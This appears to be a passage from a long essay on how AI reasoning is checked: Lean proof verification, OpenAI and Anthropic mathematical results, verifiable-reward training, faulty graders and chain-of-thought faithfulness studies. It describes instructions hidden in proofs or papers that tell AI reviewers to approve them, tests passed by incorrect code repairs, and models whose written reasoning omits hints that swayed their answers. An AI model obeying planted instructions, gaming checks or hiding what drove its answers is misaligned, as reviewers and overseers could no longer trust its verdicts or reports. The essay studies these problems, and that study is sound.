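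For some questions, a model can avoid translation by giving its answer with a proof that a program can check directly. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained small models to do this for the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 26 and 65, such a model would answer 13 and supply −2 and 1. The program checks that 13 divides both 26 and 65, and that −2 × 26 + 1 × 65 = 13. The equation implies that any number that divides both 26 and 65 also divides 13, so no common divisor can be larger.

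This verifier never accepts a wrong answer, whatever model produced it, whereas high average accuracy doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. In the general version, the verifier may query the model over several rounds and may have a small chance of accepting a wrong answer. The model may still fail to prove a correct answer, so developers have to train it to produce proofs as well as answers. The larger limitation is that someone has to design a verifier for each kind of question, and nobody knows how to design one that checks whether a summary is fair.

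### OpenAI's mathematical results

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes it as a forced version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, finding the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took 17 more.

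A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then compared the Lean proof with the written paper and found that the two do not correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is probably true, but the Lean proof does not support the paper's argument.

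On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had posed to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372, and that 42 per cent came with complete Lean proofs. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

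Errors appeared within a day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. A kernel would have rejected a faithful formal version of an argument with a wrong sign.

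Progress on the remaining manuscripts has been slow. At the end of November, Infobae still reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Buzzard had looked at 30 number theory manuscripts soon after the release. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he says that seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a formal proof.

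If a manuscript has no Lean proof, experts have to check it, and they may disagree about it or be unable to follow it. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. One of the most prominent results is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Its proof is still unverified, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times interview with the number theorist Dongryul Kim. Kim said that the result had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

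People can also check a formal statement without following the proof. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. The company asked five outside physicists to assess the proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked whether the Lean formalisation, about a million lines long, matched the problem, and said in November that they were satisfied. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof written in ordinary language. Their approval is expert judgement, but it covers less than a referee's would, because Lean's kernel had already checked the steps.

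### Tanswell and Berg's objections

Tanswell and Berg argue that computer checking doesn't remove the need to trust a language model, because the checker checks only the model's translation. If a model translates a written proof into Lean and the kernel rejects the translation, the original proof may still be valid, since there are many more ways to mistranslate a proof than to translate it correctly.

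A proof checker's acceptance of a translated proof is better evidence than a rejection, because an accidental translation error is unlikely to turn an invalid proof into a valid one. But the translation might be trivial, add an assumption, or prove a different theorem. Tanswell and Berg think that someone would have to read the formal text to rule this out, and that this may be no easier than checking the original proof.

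Tanswell and Berg also argue that checking a model's proofs gets harder as models become more reliable. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which the machine does the creative work and a person watches for errors. People are bad at watching for errors, especially rare ones. Mathematicians often read each other's proofs by looking at the main idea and asking whether the methods suit the problem, and they know where a human author is likely to make mistakes. A model can make a mistake anywhere, even in a routine passage that no competent mathematician would get wrong, and its fluent writing makes the mistake harder to notice.

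They also imagine someone hiding an instruction in a fake proof that tells the translating model to declare the proof valid. Retraction Watch reports a similar real case, in which a published biomechanics paper had an instruction for AI reviewers to give it a good review hidden in a figure, in tiny text that matched the colour of the graph.

The computer scientist Talia Ringer, whom Tanswell and Berg quote, argues that a model's unreliability doesn't matter if we use it "to generate formal proofs of theorems we have already stated", because the kernel checks the proof in the end. If a person has stated the theorem in Lean, the model's proof only has to prove that statement and doesn't have to be a faithful translation of anything. A circular proof will fail, an extra axiom will appear in the list of assumptions, and an instruction hidden in the text will have no effect on the kernel. Even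 a model with a deviant concept of addition could not get a proof accepted by relying on that concept, because the kernel applies the definition in the library.

People can separate the two jobs in practice. In *Updates*, the developer gasstationmanager (2026) warns newcomers not to trust a machine-written proof just because Lean accepts the file. He recommends keeping the theorem statements in their own folder and using separate programs to confirm that the finished proofs match them.

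The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was a much larger test of this approach. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of about 17 million lines, developed with the company's model Claude. A day later, two organisations that support Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checks on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo,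 repeated the checks and found no errors.

People didn't have to read all 17 million lines, which nobody could have done attentively. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state once a library has defined the function it concerns, so people could concentrate on those lines and definitions. The reverse-centaur argument is therefore a strong objection to asking people to read long machine-written proofs, but a much weaker one when they only have to read a short statement.

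Ringer's reply is incomplete. A theorem may need many new definitions before anyone can state it, and a mistake in one of them can change the theorem without causing an error. The reply also doesn't address proofs that a model writes in ordinary language. Hansen's team found the kind of mismatch that Tanswell and Berg predicted, even though the formal proof had passed the check.

Tanswell and Berg also want proofs to help people understand why a theorem is true. Alpöge released no readable proof and admits that he doesn't yet understand all of the argument. Mathematicians have good reason to regret this, but a proof can be valid before anyone understands it.

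### What justifies the rules

The kernel checks that a proof follows Lean's rules, which raises the question of why those rules are the right ones. The regress that threatened the taking condition shows why the obvious answer fails. In Lewis Carroll's original version, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Achilles offers the Tortoise an argument:

A. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

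B. Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Z. So the two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but asks why it has to accept the conclusion, Z. Achilles replies that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts this as another premise, C, then asks the same question about A, B and C, so Achilles never gets it to accept Z.

Carroll's regress suggests that a rule of inference can't be just another premise. In Lean, a proof of the premise "if p then q" is a function, which does nothing until the kernel's code for applying functions runs. Adding premises only adds more functions to apply. Lean avoids the regress because programmers built the rule for applying functions into the kernel. This explains how the kernel reaches conclusions, but not why they are true. The kernel's acceptance of a proof can't be independent evidence for a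 rule it uses to check that proof.

Logicians also disagree about some of the rules. For example, they disagree about a proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Let x be √2 raised to the power √2. If x is rational, it is an example. If x is irrational, then x raised to the power √2 equals 2, which is also an example. Classical mathematicians accept this proof, but intuitionists reject it because it assumes that x is either rational or irrational without establishing which. They hold that a proof that something exists should provide a way to find it.

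Lean can derive the principle behind this assumption, the law of excluded middle, from its axiom of choice, but not from its basic rules alone. A classical mathematician and an intuitionist could therefore run the same kernel on the same proof, agree about which axioms the proof uses, and still disagree about whether it proves the theorem. They would agree about 16/64, because simple arithmetic doesn't need that law.

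One response is that mathematicians choose the rules by convention, and "correct" means correct under the chosen rules. Agreement would then have a role again, in choosing the rules rather than in judging individual proofs. The philosopher W. V. Quine used Carroll's regress against this idea in 1936. Conventions have to be general, because there are infinitely many logical truths, and people need logic to work out what a general convention implies in a particular case. So convention can't be the source of all logic. The argument leaves people free to choose between systems, but not to decide what follows from the system they choose.

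Another response is that a proof is correct because someone could translate it into a formal system. Tatton-Brown (2023) rejects this in *Rigour and Proof*. He argues that rigorous proofs can always be formalised, but that this follows from their rigour and is not what makes them correct. He also points out that being formalisable in an inconsistent system shows nothing about a proof, because a contradiction can justify any step.

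The 1893 book in which Frege attacked psychologism also set out axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. Since any statement can be proved from a contradiction, a proof-checking kernel for Frege's system could have accepted a proof of the false equation 12/24 = 1/4, with every step following the rules. Following the rules of a formal system therefore isn't enough to make a conclusion correct, because the rules must also lead only from truths to truths.

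No proof inside Lean can establish that Lean's own rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The formal proofs about the checkers used for the Riemann hypothesis also rest on assumptions. Mathematicians trust Lean's axioms because they have studied closely related systems for about a century without finding a contradiction, and because the axioms give the right results wherever people can check by counting. This evidence is strong but could be misleading. If someone derived a contradiction from the axioms, mathematicians would revise the axioms and recheck the proofs.

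## Checks against answers, tests and events

Developers can formalise only a small part of what language models write. For the rest, it is often easier to check the result than the steps, either with a program or by waiting to see whether a predicted event happens. These checks don't require anyone to judge the reasoning, so they seem to avoid disagreements between raters, although they test the steps only indirectly.

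### What the program rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes a group of responses to the same question and a program scores each one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, write the reward for a response y as:

R(y) = 1 if the final answer in y is correct, and 0 otherwise

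A common training method then compares each response with the rest of its group:

advantage of y = (R(y) − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a model writes four responses when asked to simplify 16/64. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

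| Response | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides top and bottom by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| Strikes out the sixes | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| Divides top and bottom by 16, then miscopies the result | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Guesses | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |

Neither formula has a term for the steps. The advantage applies to the whole response, so training lowers the probability of everything in the response that miscopies its result, including its valid first step. If all four responses had ended in 1/4, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question, regardless of how the responses reached that answer.

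Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. They point out that rewarding a right answer with flawed steps is an error only if the developer wanted to reward valid reasoning. Usually the developer wants only a right final answer.

### Errors in keys and tests

Programs that compare final answers with a key also make mistakes, and according to Gupta and Joshi, most of these mistakes are rejections of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5 per cent were correct, and these had usually been rejected because of an unexpected language, format or notation. Another audit tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. The strictest accepted 53.8 per cent and the most lenient 95.2 per cent.

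Tests for code err more often by accepting wrong programs than by rejecting correct ones. When researchers gave the coding benchmark HumanEval 80 times as many tests, models' success rates fell by up to 28.9 per cent. In a study of SWE-bench Verified, where models repair bugs in real software, an automated attacker found an incorrect repair that passed the tests for 28.5 per cent of the sampled tasks. Adding tests does not always help. When language models wrote tests to close these gaps, 61.9 per cent of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

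The answer key can be wrong too, as the correction of FrontierMath showed. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes automated screening of the answer keys for a set of science and mathematics questions. A language model attempted each question once, then four more times if it had not matched the key, then sixteen more times if it still had not. The developers kept the question if any attempt matched. This removes keys that the model never reproduces, but it catches few plausible mistakes. Suppose a key wrongly reduces 12/24 to 1/4 by striking out the twos, and the model makes the same mistake in 5 per cent of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 21 independent attempts matches the wrong key is 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66 per cent.

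Experiments with faulty rewards are relevant to the claim that the only standard for a model's reasoning is the one its training applied. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the reward on 40 per cent of the training questions, rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones. The model's score on a set of mathematics problems still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent, close to the 75.85 per cent it reached with clean rewards. The reversed rewards had no pattern for the model to learn. In another study, the checker wrongly accepted responses that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a sound checker.

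The model trained to produce the word "python" gives false answers, but it would be reasoning almost perfectly if "correct" meant whatever training rewarded. A more careful defender of that definition could say that the model's states now have the function of producing that word and perform it well. Even if that is true of the states, the answers are still false, and the researchers could measure how wrong they were only by using the right answers.

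### Scoring a step by where it leads

Developers can also use final answers to label individual steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To estimate it, they had a model finish the solution N times from that step onwards and compared the results with the key. They gave two versions of the score:

soft score = (continuations that reach the right answer) / N

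hard score = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise

They used eight continuations per step. The counts below are invented, but they show how the scores can come apart from validity.

| Step | Valid method? | Right answers out of 8 | Soft score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/64: divide top and bottom by 16 to get 1/4 | Yes | 8 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 16/64: strike out the sixes to get 1/4 | No | 8 | 1.0 | 1 |
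| 16/64: multiply top and bottom by 7 to get 112/448 | Yes | 5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 12/24: strike out the twos to get 1/4 | No | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |

Multiplying by 7 is valid but unhelpful because it gives the model larger numbers to simplify. In the last row, the model corrects the mistake in one continuation by starting again, which is enough for a hard score of 1. Wang and colleagues trained their process reward model on hard scores because these were easier to fit into ordinary language-model training.

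The scores estimate a step's usefulness, meaning how likely a particular model is to reach the right answer from it. A stronger model would recover from more false steps and fail after fewer valid ones, so changing the model that finishes the solutions changes the labels, even though the validity of each step stays the same.

Wang and colleagues admitted that their definition introduces some noise, but training with the step scores raised one small model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent. Training with a reward model that scored only whole solutions raised it to 81.8 per cent.

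Chen, Lou and colleagues (2025) applied the method to problems with pictures in *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards*, using 16 continuations per step. They also had a language model rate steps as good, neutral or bad, with neutral meaning relevant but slightly flawed. They then counted a neutral step as correct if the solution ended in the right answer and as incorrect if it did not. Two identical neutral steps could therefore get opposite labels because of what came later in the solution.

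Labels of this kind seem to be worse for finding errors than for choosing answers. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models to find the first faulty step in a solution. Existing process reward models, including Math-Shepherd's, generally did worse than one the researchers trained on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports very low scores on this task for a model trained on pseudo-labels, or substitutes for human labels. However, Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20 per cent of the human labels in the Lightman dataset are wrong.

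### Right answers from faulty steps

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench by having people with doctoral-level training in mathematics look for the first error in solutions by 12 open models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, these annotators found a faulty step in 3.5 per cent for GSM8K, 18.8 per cent for the MATH dataset, and 32.2 and 51.8 per cent for two sets with olympiad-level problems. The rate rose with difficulty for every model.

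The annotators also counted a step as faulty if it left out something the solution needed, so some of these faults were missing justifications rather than false claims. But the researchers discarded about 30 per cent of the solutions because the annotators could not agree on them. Annotators took longer to agree on faulty solutions than on sound ones, so many of the discarded solutions were probably faulty, and the true rates may be higher.

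Estimates of how often flawed reasoning leads to right answers vary widely with the method of measurement. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69 per cent of right answers from three small models. For GSM8K alone the average was 55.4 per cent, about sixteen times the rate in ProcessBench. The two studies used different models, but both included small ones, and the choice of models seems unlikely to explain most of the difference. The newer paper counts reasoning as flawed when it falls below a threshold on the paper's own quality score, which is probably a much stricter test than asking an expert to point to an error.

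The models in ProcessBench predate the spread of reasoning models. Wu and colleagues ran their verifier on 674,000 mathematics solutions from a newer model, all of which had already passed a check on the final answer. It flagged 53,700 in at least six runs out of eight. Experts checked 50 of the flagged solutions and upheld 88 per cent of the flags, which suggests that at least 7 per cent of the whole set was faulty. In 19 of the 50, the model had changed the problem or added a false condition. Wu and colleagues think newer models make subtler errors than those in ProcessBench, so a low count may be partly due to the verifier missing more errors.

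In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model answered a physics question about the forces between pairs of magnets shown in a picture. It chose the right option but wrote that the magnets in the first pair attracted each other. The picture showed their south poles facing each other, so they would repel. A program that checked only the chosen option would have rewarded the whole response, including the false claim.

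### Whether outcome training improves the steps

Although the reward has no term for the steps, training on it can still improve them, because better steps usually lead to better answers. Wen and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. Let p be the share of a model's chains of thought that are correct, α the chance that a correct chain ends in the right answer, and β the chance that a flawed chain does. For a large group of responses with standard deviation σ, the average advantages are:

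correct chains: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

flawed chains: −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, correct chains gain on average and flawed ones lose, so training makes correct reasoning more common.

The argument depends on that assumption, and whether it holds depends on the questions. Among the 720 fractions that share a digit in the relevant places, striking out the shared digit gives the right value for only four. Suppose a model that divides out common factors gets the right value 95 per cent of the time. Across all 720 fractions, α is 0.95 and β is less than 0.01, so training would quickly eliminate digit-striking. If the training set contained only those four fractions, β would be 1. Training would then make digit-striking more common, because it is invalid but involves fewer chances for error than the valid method. Wen and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail when a bias from pretraining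 happens to produce right answers.

They also tested the idea by comparing a model before and after outcome training. Their main measure, CoT-Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K responses has both a right answer and correct reasoning. Judged only on answers, the original model caught up with the trained one as K grew. But on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. This suggests that many of the original model's extra right answers came from faulty reasoning. The difference was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and training brought no improvement on a set with many physics questions.

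These results rely on a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning, since there were too many solutions for people to read. The researchers ran the judge several times on each solution, applied strict and lenient voting rules, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. These steps deal with random errors better than they deal with a shared bias towards reasoning that looks rigorous. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model trained to score well with a process reward model lost 43 per cent of its gain in reward when its responses were rephrased. Wen and colleagues did not train their model to score well with the judge, so their result is less exposed to this problem.

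They also repeated the training themselves and tracked the steps along the way. The share of right answers with correct reasoning rose steadily. But after 180 rounds, when the model answered nearly all of the easier training questions correctly, a substantial share of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. By that point the reward could have little further effect, because almost every response already earned it.

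In a later study, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found less encouraging results. They trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle, and one of their measures was whether a reader can get an answer from the written reasoning alone. They removed the answer from the text and asked a second model for it twice, once with the original question and once without. If the two replies matched, the researchers counted the reasoning as sufficient. After training, sufficiency had fallen on 17 of the 40 tasks, even though training generally made the answers more accurate. On a matrix puzzle, for example, the model's written reasoning shrank to a vague plan while its accuracy improved.

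Reasoning can be sufficient for a reader to reach the answer without being valid. "Strike out the sixes in 16/64" would pass a test of sufficiency because a reader can follow it to 1/4. The two studies are therefore compatible. Yu and colleagues found that reasoning reliably became more sufficient only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On many of the other tasks, a model trained to answer directly did as well as one trained to reason first. In competition mathematics it is hard to reach the answer without good working, so rewarding answers also rewards the working. Where a shortcut is available, the written steps can get worse without reducing the model's reward. A small amount of training on good worked examples beforehand largely prevented this. Separately, Yu and colleagues measured whether the steps contributed to the answer at all.

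### Reasoning from evidence

Much good reasoning isn't deductively valid. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever may be wrong even if her observations are correct. Those observations can still support her conclusion, and Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how strongly.

Suppose a teacher believes that 10 per cent of her pupils simplify fractions by striking out shared digits, while the rest divide out common factors. A pupil writes 1/4 for 16/64. Digit-strikers always write this, and the others do so 90 per cent of the time. The probability that this pupil strikes out digits is now:

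(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.11

The right answer has told the teacher almost nothing about the method. Then the pupil writes 1/4 for 12/24, which digit-strikers always do and the others do only 2 per cent of the time:

(0.1 × 1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.86

The teacher's new belief can be right or wrong in several ways. Given her starting numbers, 0.86 follows by arithmetic, and 0.5 would be a mistake that anyone could prove. The starting numbers can also be wrong, because they are claims about her pupils. Finally, her belief can be checked against whether the pupil actually strikes out digits.

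A single case can't show whether 0.86 was a good estimate, so people assess many forecasts together. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a probability of 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. It is easy to be calibrated without knowing much. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated.

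The Brier score also rewards distinguishing days when the event is likely from days when it is unlikely. It is the average of (q − o)², where q is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The forecaster who always says 30 per cent scores 0.21. Another calibrated forecaster, who says 90 per cent on a quarter of the days and 10 per cent on the rest, scores 0.09. If an event's true probability is p, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse.

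### Predictable changes of mind

Bayesian reasoning also requires a current belief to equal the average of the beliefs that could follow new evidence, weighted by their probabilities. This is called the martingale property. Before seeing the first answer, the teacher can work out that her belief has a 91 per cent chance of rising from 0.10 to about 0.11 and a 9 per cent chance of falling to zero, which gives a weighted average of exactly 0.10. If she expected her belief to be higher after the answer, she should already have raised it.

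He, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested language models for it. They had a judge model read each chain of thought and estimate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the text supported a claim at different points. Then they fitted a straight line to the results:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The Martingale Score, M, should be close to zero. A positive score means beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, which the researchers call belief entrenchment.

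The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events from Metaculus and Polymarket, disputed opinions from a Reddit forum, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. Each model was given three sets of instructions for each kind of question, and the score was positive in 51 of the 54 resulting tests of chain-of-thought reasoning. The score averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for disputed opinions. At 0.037, a belief that starts at 0.9 gains about 0.03 more per step than one that starts at 0.1, which can add up over a long chain.

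For forecasts, tests with Martingale Scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. The models' forecasts were slightly better than answering 50 per cent every time when the Martingale Score was near zero, and worse when it was about 0.04. The researchers could not show the same relationship for the conference decisions, perhaps because those decisions are inconsistent. All six models are now well behind the best, and the study did not look systematically at models trained with verifiable rewards, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

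Good reasoning could also produce a positive score. If a model starts out too cautious, giving 70 per cent to events that happen 90 per cent of the time, reasoning well would predictably make it more confident. But this would improve its forecasts, so it is a poor explanation for the link between positive scores and bad Brier scores. Random errors by the judge don't explain a positive score well either. If the judge overestimates a starting belief, it will underestimate the later change, which lowers the score.

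The Martingale Score can identify a fault in reasoning about questions that have no answer key, such as disputed opinions. The judge model only has to estimate how much confidence the text expresses, not whether the opinion is right. The standard comes from probability theory, so raters who all became more entrenched in the same way would all violate it. But it is a weak standard, because a model that ignored all evidence and whose beliefs never changed would get a perfect score of zero. Coherent beliefs can also be false, so the score is useful mainly alongside a record of what happened.

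### What a record leaves open

Events don't depend on what forecasters or raters think, although people have to write the question and decide what counts as a yes. A long record of forecasts can be strong evidence about a forecasting method. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 90 per cent chance, the probability that fewer than 80 happen is below one in a thousand, so a forecaster with that result is almost certainly miscalibrated. But about ten of the events should fail to happen even for a calibrated forecaster, and nothing in the record identifies any one of those forecasts as a mistake.

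A forecast can also come true even though the reasons for it were bad. A step in reasoning from evidence is good if the premises support the conclusion as strongly as the reasoner claims, and a single outcome is weak evidence that they do.

If a step counts as correct when its type has a good record, the verdict depends on how the type is chosen. Striking out a shared digit in a fraction rarely works, but striking out the sixes in 16/64 works every time. The same line of working belongs to both types, and outcomes alone don't determine which one to count. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. One could define the type by the method the model used, but that requires finding out how the model got its answer.

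## Behavioural experiments on models' reasoning

Researchers can learn something about how a model reaches its answers without examining its internals. They change what the model reads or writes, run it again and see how the answer changes. Some of these experiments test whether the model's written steps help produce the answer. Others test whether a model that usually answers correctly is applying a general rule or relying on familiar patterns.

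### Changing the steps

Suppose a model answers 1/4 for 16/64 after writing these steps:

1. The largest common factor of 16 and 64 is 16.
2. Dividing 16 by 16 gives 1.
3. Dividing 64 by 16 gives 4.

A researcher could cut the text off after step 1 and make the model answer. If it still answers 1/4, it did not need the other two steps. She could also change the 4 in step 3 to an 8 and let the model continue. If it then answers 1/8, the answer depends on that step. Or she could add a hint to the question, such as "A professor thinks the answer is 1/8". If the model switches to 1/8 without mentioning the professor, its working leaves out something that influenced the answer.

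Lanham, Chen and colleagues used the first two designs in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They also replaced the chain of thought with meaningless filler, to see whether the extra text alone improved accuracy. The answers depended on the steps considerably more in some tasks than in others, and this dependence was only weakly related to how much the steps improved accuracy. It was greatest for one set each of algebra and logic problems, possibly because the models did badly on these without written working. Larger models' answers tended to depend less on the steps than smaller models' answers did.

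In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always (A). According to their summary, *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain of Thought Prompting*, biasing models towards wrong answers with patterns like this reduced accuracy by as much as 36 per cent, averaged across 13 tasks. The models' explanations supported the wrong answers and did not mention the pattern.

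Reasoning models mention such influences more often than earlier models, but not reliably. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found a significant improvement, but not enough to make reasoning models highly faithful in absolute terms. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time.

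These percentages depend on what counts as mentioning the hint. In the DeepSeek R1 study, a language model judged whether each response mentioned it, and changing the judge's instructions changed the rates by similar amounts for every model. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

A model may also leave out a hint and still give an accurate but incomplete account of its reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this explains many of the omissions. When the researchers sampled more responses to each question, mentions of hints attributed to a professor became much more common, while mentions of hints hidden in black squares or metadata hardly increased. If models' faithfulness varied only by chance, mentions of all the hints should have increased similarly. But the study's automatic judge was poor. Only 36 per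 cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. The researchers also accept that a model might reach its answer by several routes at once and describe one that did not use the hint.

More recent measurements of faithfulness vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an evaluation by Young of 12 open-weight models, the largest with 685 billion parameters. Their faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and depended more on training method than on size. The paper also cites a 2026 result in which training with verifiable rewards lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

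### When the steps matter

Jia and Mu tested when a model's answer depends on its steps. They collected questions that a model had answered correctly with at least three steps of working. Then they changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Some changes altered a number, and others confidently asserted a wrong option. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters:

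| Questions | Accuracy without interference | Wrong answers after a changed step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning puzzles) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Changing steps in the model's reasoning affected its answers more on questions it found harder. When Jia and Mu altered numbers in the reasoning for difficult multistep arithmetic, the model answered incorrectly 64.5 per cent of the time. On easy problems, it could apparently reach the answer whatever the reasoning text contained. Early changes also caused more errors than late ones.

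Some of these figures are too high. When two people relabelled a random sample, the model had followed the error in 24 per cent of BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44 per cent under the original labels. Their figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15 per cent and zero, so the pattern remains. It is much harder to tell whether a model that reached the right answer had ignored the error or noticed it. The share counted as ignoring it ranged from 4 to 89 per cent, depending on the instructions to the judge model.

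A small model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 followed errors much less often, in 16.8 per cent of cases on BIG-Bench Hard. All the models in the study had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the largest current models show the same pattern.

A model that follows an inserted error can still be reasoning validly. If 64 divided by 16 were 8, then 16/64 would be 1/8, so a model that writes 1/8 after the altered step has drawn a valid conclusion from a false premise. Noticing the mistake would be better, but a model that gives the correct answer, 1/4, without comment may simply not have used the altered step.

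These tests can also miss a step's contribution. Suppose a model has memorised that 16/64 is 1/4 and also works it out in writing, and either would be enough to produce the answer. Altering the working won't change the answer, because the model can still recall it, but the working may still have contributed in the original run.

### Valid text that does no work

If the model has only memorized the answer and the three steps have no influence on it, the steps are still correct, because 16 is the largest common factor and both divisions are right. A reader can use them to confirm that 16/64 is 1/4. But they aren't the reason the model wrote 1/4, and it would still have written 1/4 if it had struck out the sixes instead.

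In that case the written steps are correct, but the model got the answer by recalling a fact rather than by following them. The steps are therefore poor evidence of how the model will handle the next fraction, since its memory may fail even when its written working is valid.

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues tested whether a model's written working has to be about the problem to be useful. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how the standard search algorithm A\* explored it, and a correct path. The records use a fixed notation, so a program can replay each operation the model writes and detect illegal actions, such as moving into a wall.

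For a second group of models, the researchers swapped the records between mazes, so that each maze came with a valid record of a search through a different maze, followed by the right path through the maze itself. This is like teaching a pupil to simplify 16/64 by showing the working for 26/65, where the top and bottom are divided by 13, and then giving 1/4, the correct answer for 16/64.

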